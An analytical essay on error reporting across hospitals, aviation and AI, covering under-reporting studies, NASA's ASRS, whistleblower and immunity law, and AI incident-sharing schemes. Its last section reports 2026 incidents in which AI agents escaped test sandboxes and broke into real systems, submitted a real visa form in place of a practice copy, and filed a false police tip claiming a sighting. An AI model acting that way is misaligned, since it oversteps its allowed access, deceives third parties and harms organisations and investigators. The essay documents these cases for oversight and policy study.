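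*Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department* (Küng, Carrel and colleagues, 2013) shows how much some of these obstacles matter. The researchers gave 119 nurses in Bern a pocket booklet of short, anonymous forms. For one month, the nurses were to fill in a form after every medication error, or at the end of the shift if there had been none, and put it in a box on the ward. They handed in 987 forms, of which 288 described an error and another 49 described an error that a nurse had prevented. In the same month, the department reported 7 medication errors through the hospital's ordinary incident system, which the nurses had been told to keep using as usual.

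Nearly half of the errors on the forms, about 139, were doses given more than 30 minutes early or late. The ordinary system received just one of those, presumably because nurses don't think a late tablet is worth an incident report. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even without timing errors, the forms recorded about 149 errors and the ordinary system about 6.

Küng and colleagues suspect that some nurses distrusted the ordinary system because it required a computer login, which made its anonymity doubtful. This is plausible, but the booklet also differed in other ways. It was quick to use and listed exactly what counted as an error, and the researchers visited daily to explain it. It also asked for an answer on every shift, so saying nothing was no longer the default. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

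Even so, the forms probably missed many errors. In *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies in which observers followed nurses and compared each dose with the prescription. The median error rate in the main group of studies, excluding timing errors, was 10.5 percent. The comparable figure from the Bern forms is about 28 errors in 24,617 doses, or roughly 0.1 percent. The form did not cover omitted doses or unauthorised drugs, and the Bern nurses may have been unusually careful, but these factors are unlikely to explain most of a hundredfold difference. An anonymous form removes much of the fear and effort of reporting, but nurses still can't report errors they don't notice.

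Under-reporting can also distort comparisons between groups of workers. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a book chapter, gives figures for US railways from 1997 to 2000. Direct employees had 119 deaths and 33,738 recorded injuries, or 284 injuries for each death. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 recorded injuries, or 47 for each death (the chapter prints 77, which doesn't match its own figures). Contractors may be more reluctant to report injuries, which would lower the ratio because a death is much harder to leave out of the records than a sprained wrist. They may also do work in which accidents are more often fatal, and these figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

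### What computer searches find

Hospitals also use programs to search their electronic records. One hospital tested such a program on nine medical and surgical units for eight months, alongside chart review and voluntary reports that the researchers had prompted nurses and pharmacists to make. The researchers were looking for adverse drug events, which are injuries from drug treatment. Some of these injuries involve no error, so the results are not directly comparable with those from Sydney.

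The three methods together found 617 events. Chart review found 398 of them (65 percent), the computer 275 (45 percent) and the prompted reports only 23 (4 percent). The computer required 11 hours of staff time a week and chart review required 55, so the computer found far more events per hour of work. The events it found were also somewhat more likely to be severe.

The methods overlapped surprisingly little. Chart review and the computer had only 76 events in common, so chart reviewers missed 199 of the computer's 275 events even though they read the same patients' records. Staff reported 23 events, and the published totals imply that 20 of them were missed by both other methods. A hospital that dropped voluntary reporting because it produced only 4 percent of the events would have missed nearly all of those events. With so little overlap, there were probably many events that all three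 methods missed.

The program used rules to look for signs of trouble, such as an order for naloxone, an antidote to opioids. That rule misses a patient who gets too much of an opioid and recovers without the antidote. Only 16 percent of the program's alerts were correct at first, and 23 percent after the researchers revised the rules.

Well-chosen rules can still find much more than staff report. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a set of 21 triggers found adverse drug events at 37 times the rate of the hospital's voluntary reports. But more rules cannot help if the record lacks the facts needed to recognise the error. On the wards that Mansouri and colleagues studied in Tehran, nurses used the wrong volume of liquid to dissolve a powdered drug in 231 of the 253 cases where that error was possible. If the chart records only that the patient received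 the drug, no search of it will find this error. An AI agent's log may have a similar gap, since it can contain every tool call but no record of what the user actually wanted.

### Errors in the hangar

Observers have also found frequent errors in aircraft maintenance. *Mining Maintenance Data* (Werfelman, 2013) describes a survey by Langer and Braithwaite of Cranfield University, who adapted LOSA for a British maintenance facility. Observers recorded errors in 86 percent of observations, mostly procedural errors linked to noncompliance. Most had no consequences, but in 34 percent of observations errors led to an undesired state. For example, mechanics had left areas of the aircraft unchecked for damage or certified a job before completing the checklist.

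These percentages show that errors were common in work that would mostly have looked successful from the outside. The article gives no count of incident reports or inspection findings for the same jobs, so readers can't calculate how many errors those channels missed.

Langer and Braithwaite use an accident to explain why that matters. In June 2003 a large access door came off a Boeing 777 after take-off from Gatwick and damaged the fuselage, the fin and some cabin windows. British investigators thought it likely that only one of the door's 13 catches had been fastened during maintenance. Between the maintenance and the accident, nine people carried out 11 walk-round inspections without noticing the problem, so they could not report it. The investigators added that this departure from procedure may have been common, in which case the mechanics may not have thought there was anything to report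 either.

Langer and Braithwaite argue that an observation programme could have identified the weakness in advance. That is possible, because an observer who watches a mechanic close a door is more likely to notice a problem than someone who walks past later. But the argument relies on hindsight, and the observer would have had to watch that task and check the catches.

### What observers miss

Observation covers only a small sample of the work. An error that happens once in 100,000 doses had about a 7 percent chance of turning up among the 7,451 doses that the Sydney observers watched. Incident reports and computer alerts can, in principle, cover every dose. Berdot and colleagues point out that observation takes too much time to keep up for very long.

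The sample may also leave out the riskiest work. In Tehran, the observer watched morning and evening shifts but not night shifts, and the study covered only 32 commonly used drugs. The researchers left out unusual drugs because the nurses might not know how to prepare them, but one might expect more errors with unfamiliar drugs.

To recognize an error, an observer also needs to know what the correct action was. Hospital observers usually treat the doctor's order as correct, so they don't count an error when a nurse gives the wrong drug because a doctor prescribed it. The Sydney researchers found prescribing errors only because they also audited the records.

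Intentions are even harder to observe, as LOSA's critics pointed out about pilots. A pilot who landed with the gear up told NASA's reporting system that new noise-cancelling headsets had blocked the sound of the warning horn. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, three people then tried the headsets on the ground and confirmed this. An observer in the cockpit who heard the horn and saw the pilot do nothing might have blamed inattention.

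Observers also make mistakes. Rajakumar, Rajah and colleagues (2025), in *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, reviewed 23 studies, nearly all of which used direct observation. Twelve relied on a single observer, and only six reported whether anyone had validated the data.

For these reasons, the method that finds the most errors is not necessarily the best one for everyday use. *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice* (Manias, 2013) compared seven methods and concluded that there was too little evidence to prefer one for routine use. Because the methods find mostly different errors, there is good reason to use several, with observation reserved for limited periods.

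### What counts as an error

Some of the gap between observation and reporting comes from how broadly researchers define an error. In the main group of studies that Berdot and colleagues reviewed, the median error rate was 10.5 percent without timing errors and 25.2 percent when doses given more than an hour early or late also counted as errors. The two medians came from different sets of studies, so timing may not account for the whole difference, but timing errors plainly make up a large part of many headline rates. In Sydney, 79 percent of the errors in giving drugs were procedural, such as not checking a patient's identification.

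The choice of denominator matters just as much. In Tehran, the observer watched 525 doses and recorded 1,568 errors. Dividing errors by doses gives a rate of 298 percent, or about three errors per dose. Mansouri and colleagues prefer to divide by the 5,347 errors that could have occurred, which gives 29.3 percent. The most common error was giving the drug at the wrong rate. Another 243 errors involved exposing the drug to light before use, and only 16 were wrong doses. Such differences in counting probably help explain why the studies reviewed by Rajakumar and colleagues put the rate of intravenous errors anywhere from 5.0 to 62.9 percent.

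Most observed errors do no serious harm. In the 18 studies whose severity ratings Berdot and colleagues could put on a common scale, most errors were minor and none were fatal. A hospital might reasonably not want a report on every late tablet, and a reporting system that catches 1 percent of errors could still be adequate if that 1 percent included most of the dangerous ones.

Small errors may also not reveal the causes of large ones. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes a study by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways. Organisational and managerial problems made up 54 percent of the causes of unsafe acts but 30 percent of the causes of near misses. Technical faults, such as slippery rails, made up 1 percent and 21 percent respectively. A railway that studied only unsafe acts would therefore have learned very little about the technical faults that contributed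 to near misses. According to the chapter, the result may be specific to railways.

Reporting systems miss most errors even when only the clinically important ones are counted. In Sydney, staff reported only 13 in every 1,000 clinically important prescribing errors, though this was about ten times the rate for prescribing errors in general.

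## What protects people who report errors?

Rules that protect people who report errors deal mainly with fear of the consequences, which is one of several reasons staff may keep quiet. Such rules cannot lead staff to report errors that nobody noticed, which made up most of the important prescribing errors in the Australian hospital studies.

Different people can hurt a reporter in different ways. A regulator can suspend a licence, an employer can dismiss someone, and a lawyer for an injured person can use a frank report as evidence. Reporting schemes therefore combine up to five elements:

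- Concealed identity keeps the reporter's name from anyone who might act on it.
- Limited immunity stops an authority from penalising the error itself, on stated conditions.
- An independent holder keeps the reports away from both the regulator and the employer.
- A ban on retaliation stops an employer from punishing somebody for making a report.
- Limits on use in court keep the report out of lawsuits, prosecutions or official proceedings.

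A ban on retaliation protects people from punishment for making a report, while immunity protects them from punishment for the error they report. If a nurse reports that she gave the wrong dose, a ban on retaliation stops the hospital from dismissing her for the report, but not for the dose. A whistleblower who reports an employer's misconduct mostly needs the ban, while someone who reports their own mistake needs immunity as well. Aviation's rules are designed for people who report their own mistakes, but AI law so far mostly protects whistleblowers.

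### One report to NASA

The pilot who wrote about AI reporting in CircleID once reported his own error to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). While flying around California, he clipped a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he took it as permission to enter. The mistake caused no harm, but the same mix-up could recur in worse conditions.

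The FAA started this programme in April 1975. That August, it agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not penalise them. The current rules are in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular that the FAA still listed as active in May 2025.

Under these rules, a report like the pilot's arrives with an identification strip carrying his name and contact details. NASA first screens it for crimes and accidents. It forwards reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, all with the name still attached. NASA tells people not to send it either kind of report.

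A report about straying into the wrong airspace passes the screen. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and active and retired pilots, can use the strip to contact the reporter and ask what happened. NASA then time-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and deletes anything in the report that might identify anyone. The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards, whereas LOSA's forms are anonymous from the start.

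Urgent reports go to the FAA after names are removed. Other reports may never become public in detail, since according to the FAA's *Business Rules* less than 20 percent of reports enter the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how often pilots stray into controlled airspace, or even to how often they report it.

Meanwhile the FAA may learn about the flight from radar or from the controller. It cannot use the pilot's report against him, because an FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids using ASRS reports or information derived from them in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. But the regulation does nothing about the radar evidence. For that he needs a separate waiver, which is in the circular. The FAA may still find that he broke the rules, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if he meets four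 conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found him in violation in the five years before the event.
4. He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

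The returned strip is the reporter's proof that he met the fourth condition. NASA keeps no copy, so he alone decides whether to reveal that he filed a report.

The waiver is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. It does not mention revoking a licence, which is worse than suspending one. The finding of a violation also remains, which would presumably prevent the person who reported from using the waiver again for five years. The circular states that, unlike the regulation, it does not have the force of law. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers who have their own reporting programme.

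Immunity also helps most with violations that the FAA was likely to discover anyway. A pilot who has crossed a boundary on radar has a strong reason to file within 10 days. But immunity gives almost nothing to a pilot who did the descent checklist from memory, since nobody was going to penalise an error that nobody else knew about. Such reports depend more on confidentiality, and on pilots believing that someone will use what they send. The FAA maintains that nobody has breached ASRS confidentiality since NASA took over.

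These rules do not bind employers. An airline that learned about a violation in some other way could discipline the pilot even if he had a strip from NASA.

### Promises from employers and limits in court

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) fills this gap by including the employer in the agreement. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee with members from the FAA, the employer and the union or other employee representative reviews each report and votes on whether to accept it. If all members vote to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action over an apparent violation, and the committee works out how to correct the problem. If they reject the report, the reporter could face enforcement.

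Committees normally reject reports involving crime, drug or alcohol use, falsification, or intentional disregard for safety. An airline's agreement typically also stops it from using an accepted report for discipline. According to the FAA's current circular, *AC 120-66C*, voluntary programmes aim to find hazards so that they can be reduced or removed. The airline and the regulator both help run ASAP, so it is less independent than ASRS, but they can act on a report in ways that NASA cannot.

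US courts have disagreed about whether ASAP reports are protected from disclosure in lawsuits. After an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's reports a qualified privilege, so the plaintiffs could not obtain them without showing a strong need. After the Comair crash at Lexington in 2006, a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise such a privilege. A pilot writing a report therefore can't be sure that it will stay out of court.

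EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. They can report anything else voluntarily. Reports usually go to the employer first and then to a national authority, which must not record personal details in its database. Member states must not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they know about only because of a report, and employers must not penalise staff because of a report.

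The regulation protects people who were ordinarily careless, but not anyone who commits wilful misconduct or who disregards an obvious risk so badly that they fail in their basic professional duty and cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may judge a case differently from the aviation authority.

Unlike many reporting laws, the regulation also protects people mentioned in someone else's report. A first officer who reports a mistake on the flight deck usually also reports the captain's part in it. If the regulation protected only the report's author, crew members would have a reason to leave each other out.

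The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals almost the opposite of the protection ASRS gives pilots. It offers no immunity for medical errors, but it strongly protects reports from being used in court. When a hospital collects reports and analyses and sends them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that meets federal requirements, they become "patient safety work product". Lawyers generally cannot demand this material or use it as evidence in civil, criminal or administrative cases. A judge can allow it in a criminal case only after finding in private that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from retaliating against people who report in good faith.

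The injured patient can still sue, because medical records do not become protected when a hospital copies them into a report. In principle, the Act protects the hospital's discussion of an error but not the facts, though the boundary between the two has been disputed. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that the Act did not let a hospital withhold records of adverse incidents that the state's constitution entitles patients to see. A nurse's protection under the same federal law may therefore vary by state.

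### Denmark before and after 2001

The best-known evidence that legal protection increases reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. Before 2001, a controller who reported losing the required separation between two aircraft risked a penalty, and journalists could ask to see the report under freedom-of-information law. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory but promised immunity to anyone who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. The law also closed the reports to the public and set penalties for disclosing them.

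Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, counted about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in its first year. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 65 times as many errors. If the true number of reportable events stayed roughly the same, at least 98 percent of them went unreported under the old system.

But the new system probably also took in many kinds of event that nobody had been expected to report before. Comparing only losses of separation is fairer, and Naviair's figures for these still rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. This roughly threefold rise suggests that controllers had previously not reported about two out of three of these events.

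The count can't show which part of the law was responsible for the rise. Parliament introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy together, and Naviair promoted the new system to its staff. Any of these could have produced much of the rise. There was also no comparison group, though chance or a busier year could hardly explain such a large increase.

The count also doesn't show how many errors still went unreported. Finding that out would require an independent record of the same events, such as radar data on every loss of separation. The Sydney researchers made this kind of comparison when they checked incident reports against errors they had found themselves. More reports give the people running the system more information, but whether flying becomes safer depends on how they use it.

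### What someone reporting an AI error has now

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law, but many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter.

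The gap in protection is wider for errors. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files, both the deletion and the engineer's decision to give it access may be legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of the legal risks. It forbids developers of frontier AI models, those trained with the most computing power, from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

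That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. People outside the company have no good way to check this, and colleagues considering speaking up have to guess whether it is true.

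The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not protect an employee who reports that an AI customer-service agent keeps cancelling the wrong orders, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply if the conduct seemed illegal.

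SB 53 may not last in its present form either. The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By late November, Trahan had circulated a summary under which more protective state laws would remain, but no bill text had followed (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Neither article makes clear what would happen to the protection for employees.

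In the EU, the AI Act has since August 2026 extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can go straight to an outside authority. Whoever receives the report must keep their identity confidential. If an employer then penalises them, it has to prove that it had some other justification. These protections cover more people than SB 53 and do not require a catastrophe, but they do require an infringement, and many errors by AI systems would not be infringements.

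The US has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to fast-track it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and the bill was still pending on November 5. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category partly addresses the complaint in the open letter, because the danger itself need not be illegal.

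Companies can also set up their own reporting channels. By September 2026, OpenAI had one for employees to report incidents involving its models. Such a channel is probably the quickest way to reach someone who can fix the problem. However, no independent party holds the reports, and employees have to trust the company's promise to protect them unless a law such as SB 53 backs it up.

None of these laws gives reporters immunity for their own errors. An engineer who approves an agent's faulty change and then reports it may have some protection from retaliation if the change was serious enough or illegal, but the company could still dismiss the engineer for approving it. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace has a better reason to report than the engineer, at least where the regulator is concerned.

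Researchers outside the companies may break the rules just by looking for errors. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2024 that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited some safety research, so researchers risked a ban or legal action. In March that year, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules on testing and disclosure.

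A safe harbour is limited immunity granted by the company under study instead of the state. It resembles the agreement an airline signs before a LOSA, except that researchers have no union to negotiate it for them. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. The dispute is mostly over whether to protect people who look for wrong, biased or dangerous outputs as well.

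### Where AI companies can report

Companies have begun to share some of their problems with each other. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which it treats as a formal process. Members can, for example, informally brief a government agency on early test results. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have agreed procedures for sharing vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and information about serious biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Ordinary errors in everyday use get much less attention.

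The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closer to an ASRS for AI companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft on August 4 and named ASRS as a model. Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, analyse them together without assigning blame, and use what they learn to develop tests and guidance. The coalition behind it has more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

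Joining the exchange would be voluntary, but members would have to meet reporting deadlines and preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Channel Dive lists deadlines of 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and other limits.

SAFE reportedly offers no formal legal protection in return. A private body could offer little, since it cannot bind a court or a regulator, and the draft leaves existing legal duties in place. A company that joins would therefore create a careful, dated record of its own failures, which an opponent in a lawsuit might be able to obtain. ASRS, by contrast, gives the pilot the only proof of who wrote the report and removes the names from everything else.

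SAFE also differs from ASRS in who runs it. The Linux Foundation wants a neutral exchange that no single vendor controls, but the pilot writing in CircleID points out that governments and standards bodies would only be "non-controlling observers". He also argues that reports should stay confidential and lessons be public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved does not decide alone. This seems right, because other users of a faulty tool need to know what went wrong but rarely which company it happened to first.

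The US federal government began building its own reporting process in October 2026. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force (the administration now calls AI "super intelligence") told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). On October 16, three federal agencies published ten recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

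It isn't entirely clear whether companies have to report. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying coverage by Axios and Anadolu Agency, quotes the task force's position that reporting is a national security duty and not voluntary. It adds that no mechanism or sanction had been described. On October 17, task force head Jay Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due 120 days after October 4, around the beginning of February 2027.

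The ten practices are voluntary. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency. The practices are mainly for training and evaluation, although deployers can use them too. They also include keeping tamper-resistant logs and writing after-action reports.

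They offer no immunity and do not address legal privilege. The National Law Review article therefore advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that existing protections apply. This advice is sensible for a company but a problem for everyone else, because sharing a privileged document widely can destroy the privilege. A company that follows the advice may therefore be least willing to share its frankest account of an error.

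Enforcement also remains possible. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants the government to be able to check companies' claims and pursue enforcement. That aim is reasonable, but it means a company cannot treat the people receiving its reports as it would treat NASA.

Other plans are less developed. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and how organisations should share them. Better forms would help, but they would not settle what a company risks by filling one in.

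### The regimes side by side

The table covers both laws that protect individuals and schemes in which companies report. "No" means the regime itself does not provide the element, though another law might.

| Regime | Concealed identity | Limited immunity | Independent holder | Ban on retaliation | Limits on use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Yes | Yes, from FAA fines and suspensions | Yes, NASA | No | FAA enforcement only |
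| Airline action programmes (ASAP) | Partly | Yes, for accepted reports | No, the FAA, airline and union share control | Usually, by agreement | Uncertain |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Yes | Yes, for honest mistakes, subject to criminal law | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| US Patient Safety Act | Yes | No | Yes, a patient safety organisation | Yes | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Anonymous channel at the largest developers | No | No | Yes, for certain employees | No |
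| EU whistleblower rules for the AI Act | Yes | Not for the reporter's own error | Reporter can choose an outside authority | Yes | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Confidential company reports | No | Proposed | None announced | No |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | No | No | No, government agencies receive reports | No | No |

The AI rows have almost nothing under immunity or limits on use in court, the two elements that matter most to someone who has made a mistake and expects others to find out. But some of the older regimes are weaker than they look in the table, because a "yes" can come with a long list of exclusions.

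### Should companies get immunity?

Promising companies immunity for what they report could make SAFE or the federal process more attractive. A reader who commented on the CircleID article doubted that lawmakers would agree, especially after a summer in which several AI agents had escaped their limits. An AI company has far more resources than a pilot, and its failures can injure people who never agreed to take the risk. If reporting a failure removed the penalty, a careless company could protect itself just by filing reports.

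The same reader also objected that outsiders have more trouble detecting AI failures than aviation errors. An air traffic controller can spot an aircraft in the wrong place without anyone's report, but the public often learns about an AI system's failure only when the company discloses it. A company that can already stay quiet safely has little reason to accept immunity, even though the government gives up little by promising not to penalise failures it would never have discovered. ASRS works partly because pilots know that the FAA may find out anyway, so immunity for AI companies would probably need to be combined with independent detection.

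The pilot replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record. That would help the industry, but it wouldn't give any one company much reason to report first.

Supporters of immunity can answer the objection about negligence by limiting the promise to individuals who promptly report honest mistakes. ASRS already excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and EU aviation law excludes severe disregard of an obvious risk. Under such a rule, the engineer who approved an agent's faulty change could report it within, say, ten days and keep their job. The company would still have to compensate anyone it had harmed, so the public would lose very little.

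This reply mostly works for individuals. The Danish figures suggest that people report much more under such a promise, though it's unclear how much of the rise came from immunity. The reply works less well for companies. Straying across a boundary after a garbled radio message is clearly inadvertent, but releasing a model with a known weakness is a decision, often approved by several people. Someone would have to judge whether it was an honest mistake, perhaps a committee like the one that reviews ASAP reports, but AI companies have almost no unions to fill the union's seat.

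Protecting only individuals also has a weakness. If the company remains fully liable for whatever its employees write down, managers have a reason to discourage written reports, and the employees' immunity would not help much if those reports never left the company.

Aviation does offer companies some protection. *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (AviationPros, 2009) describes a separate FAA programme that encourages airlines and other certificate holders to disclose their own violations before inspectors detect them. The company must also correct the problem. The article describes a court case that supported an individual's right to seek immunity under the same programme, so aviation has not always clearly separated protection for companies from protection for people either. However, the programme depends on inspectors who might find the violation first, and AI regulators mostly lack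 such inspectors.

The Patient Safety Act may be a better model for AI companies, because it protects the analysis of an error without excusing the error. Courts could obtain transcripts and automated logs, as they can medical records, but not the company's own account of what went wrong once the company had sent it to an outside body. Someone harmed by an AI agent could still sue for negligence and use the logs to prove it.

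With this privilege, companies could try to shield inconvenient facts by moving them into the protected report, as the litigation in Florida illustrates. The plaintiff would also need the original logs, but the company decides how long to keep them unless a rule requires preservation. The federal practices recommend preserving such evidence but do not require it, and a privilege without a firm duty to keep logs would give companies too much protection.

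Nearly all of these protections begin when somebody files a report, so they would not cover an engineer whose mistake a reviewer found in a transcript. An AI company that wanted to read its employees' transcripts would have to promise the employees protection beforehand, as airlines do before a LOSA.

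## Which AI errors went unreported?

Few of the AI errors that became public in 2026 came to light because somebody reported them at the time. In most of the well-documented cases, a company found the error in its own stored transcripts, often months later and only after something else had prompted it to look.

In one case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted that instead. Hoefer links this to 20 visa applications that the State Department received from Anthropic's models, although PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the agency in its example. All 20 applications were incomplete, so the department processed none of them.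 It learned where they had come from when Anthropic contacted it on October 8.

The dates of the applications are less certain. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's Greek report, *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, also dates one to May 2026, but dates the other 19 to August 2026. Anthropic discovered its latest batch of incidents in late September 2026, according to a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The 19 applications therefore went unnoticed for either less than two months or more than a year.

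In another test, on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page collected tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and submitted the form. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the department on October 7.

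Anthropic began searching its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs of the company's cybersecurity tests. By the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, six runs in all, in which a model had broken into an organisation's real systems. The models had been told to attack fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

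In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that was to investigate the breaches independently, when it found a set that that search had missed. The set contained a fourth breach, from January.

Hugging Face, by contrast, learned of the break-in without OpenAI's help. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

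| Case | Happened (2026) | Noticed | By whom | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic breach | January | August | Anthropic | Gathering transcripts for METR | 6 to 8 months |
| Three breaches disclosed on July 30 | From April | July 24 | Anthropic | Search of test transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest |
| One visa application | May | Late September | Anthropic | Probably transcript review | 4 to 5 months |
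| Hugging Face breach | July 11 to 13 | By July 16 | Hugging Face | The victim's own disclosure | 5 days at most, but 7 to 9 until OpenAI made the link |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic | Probably transcript review | 72 days |
| 19 visa applications | August (or August 2025) | Late September | Anthropic | Probably transcript review | Under 2 months (or over a year) |

The word "probably" is there because Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by PJ Media, that the transcript review found most of the October cases.

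The delays in the table end when somebody noticed the error, but the people affected waited longer. Hoefer distinguishes several clocks that start at different moments, and the Philadelphia case shows why they need separate attention. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip because nobody had looked, and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened those 81 days by only six.

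OpenAI disclosed more cases of its own in September. It apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian health data portal, which CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* calls the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. Infosecurity Magazine mentions an incident on a German wiki. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says OpenAI's agents also interacted unexpectedly with US agency websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also says that Transluce, an outside lab, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's.

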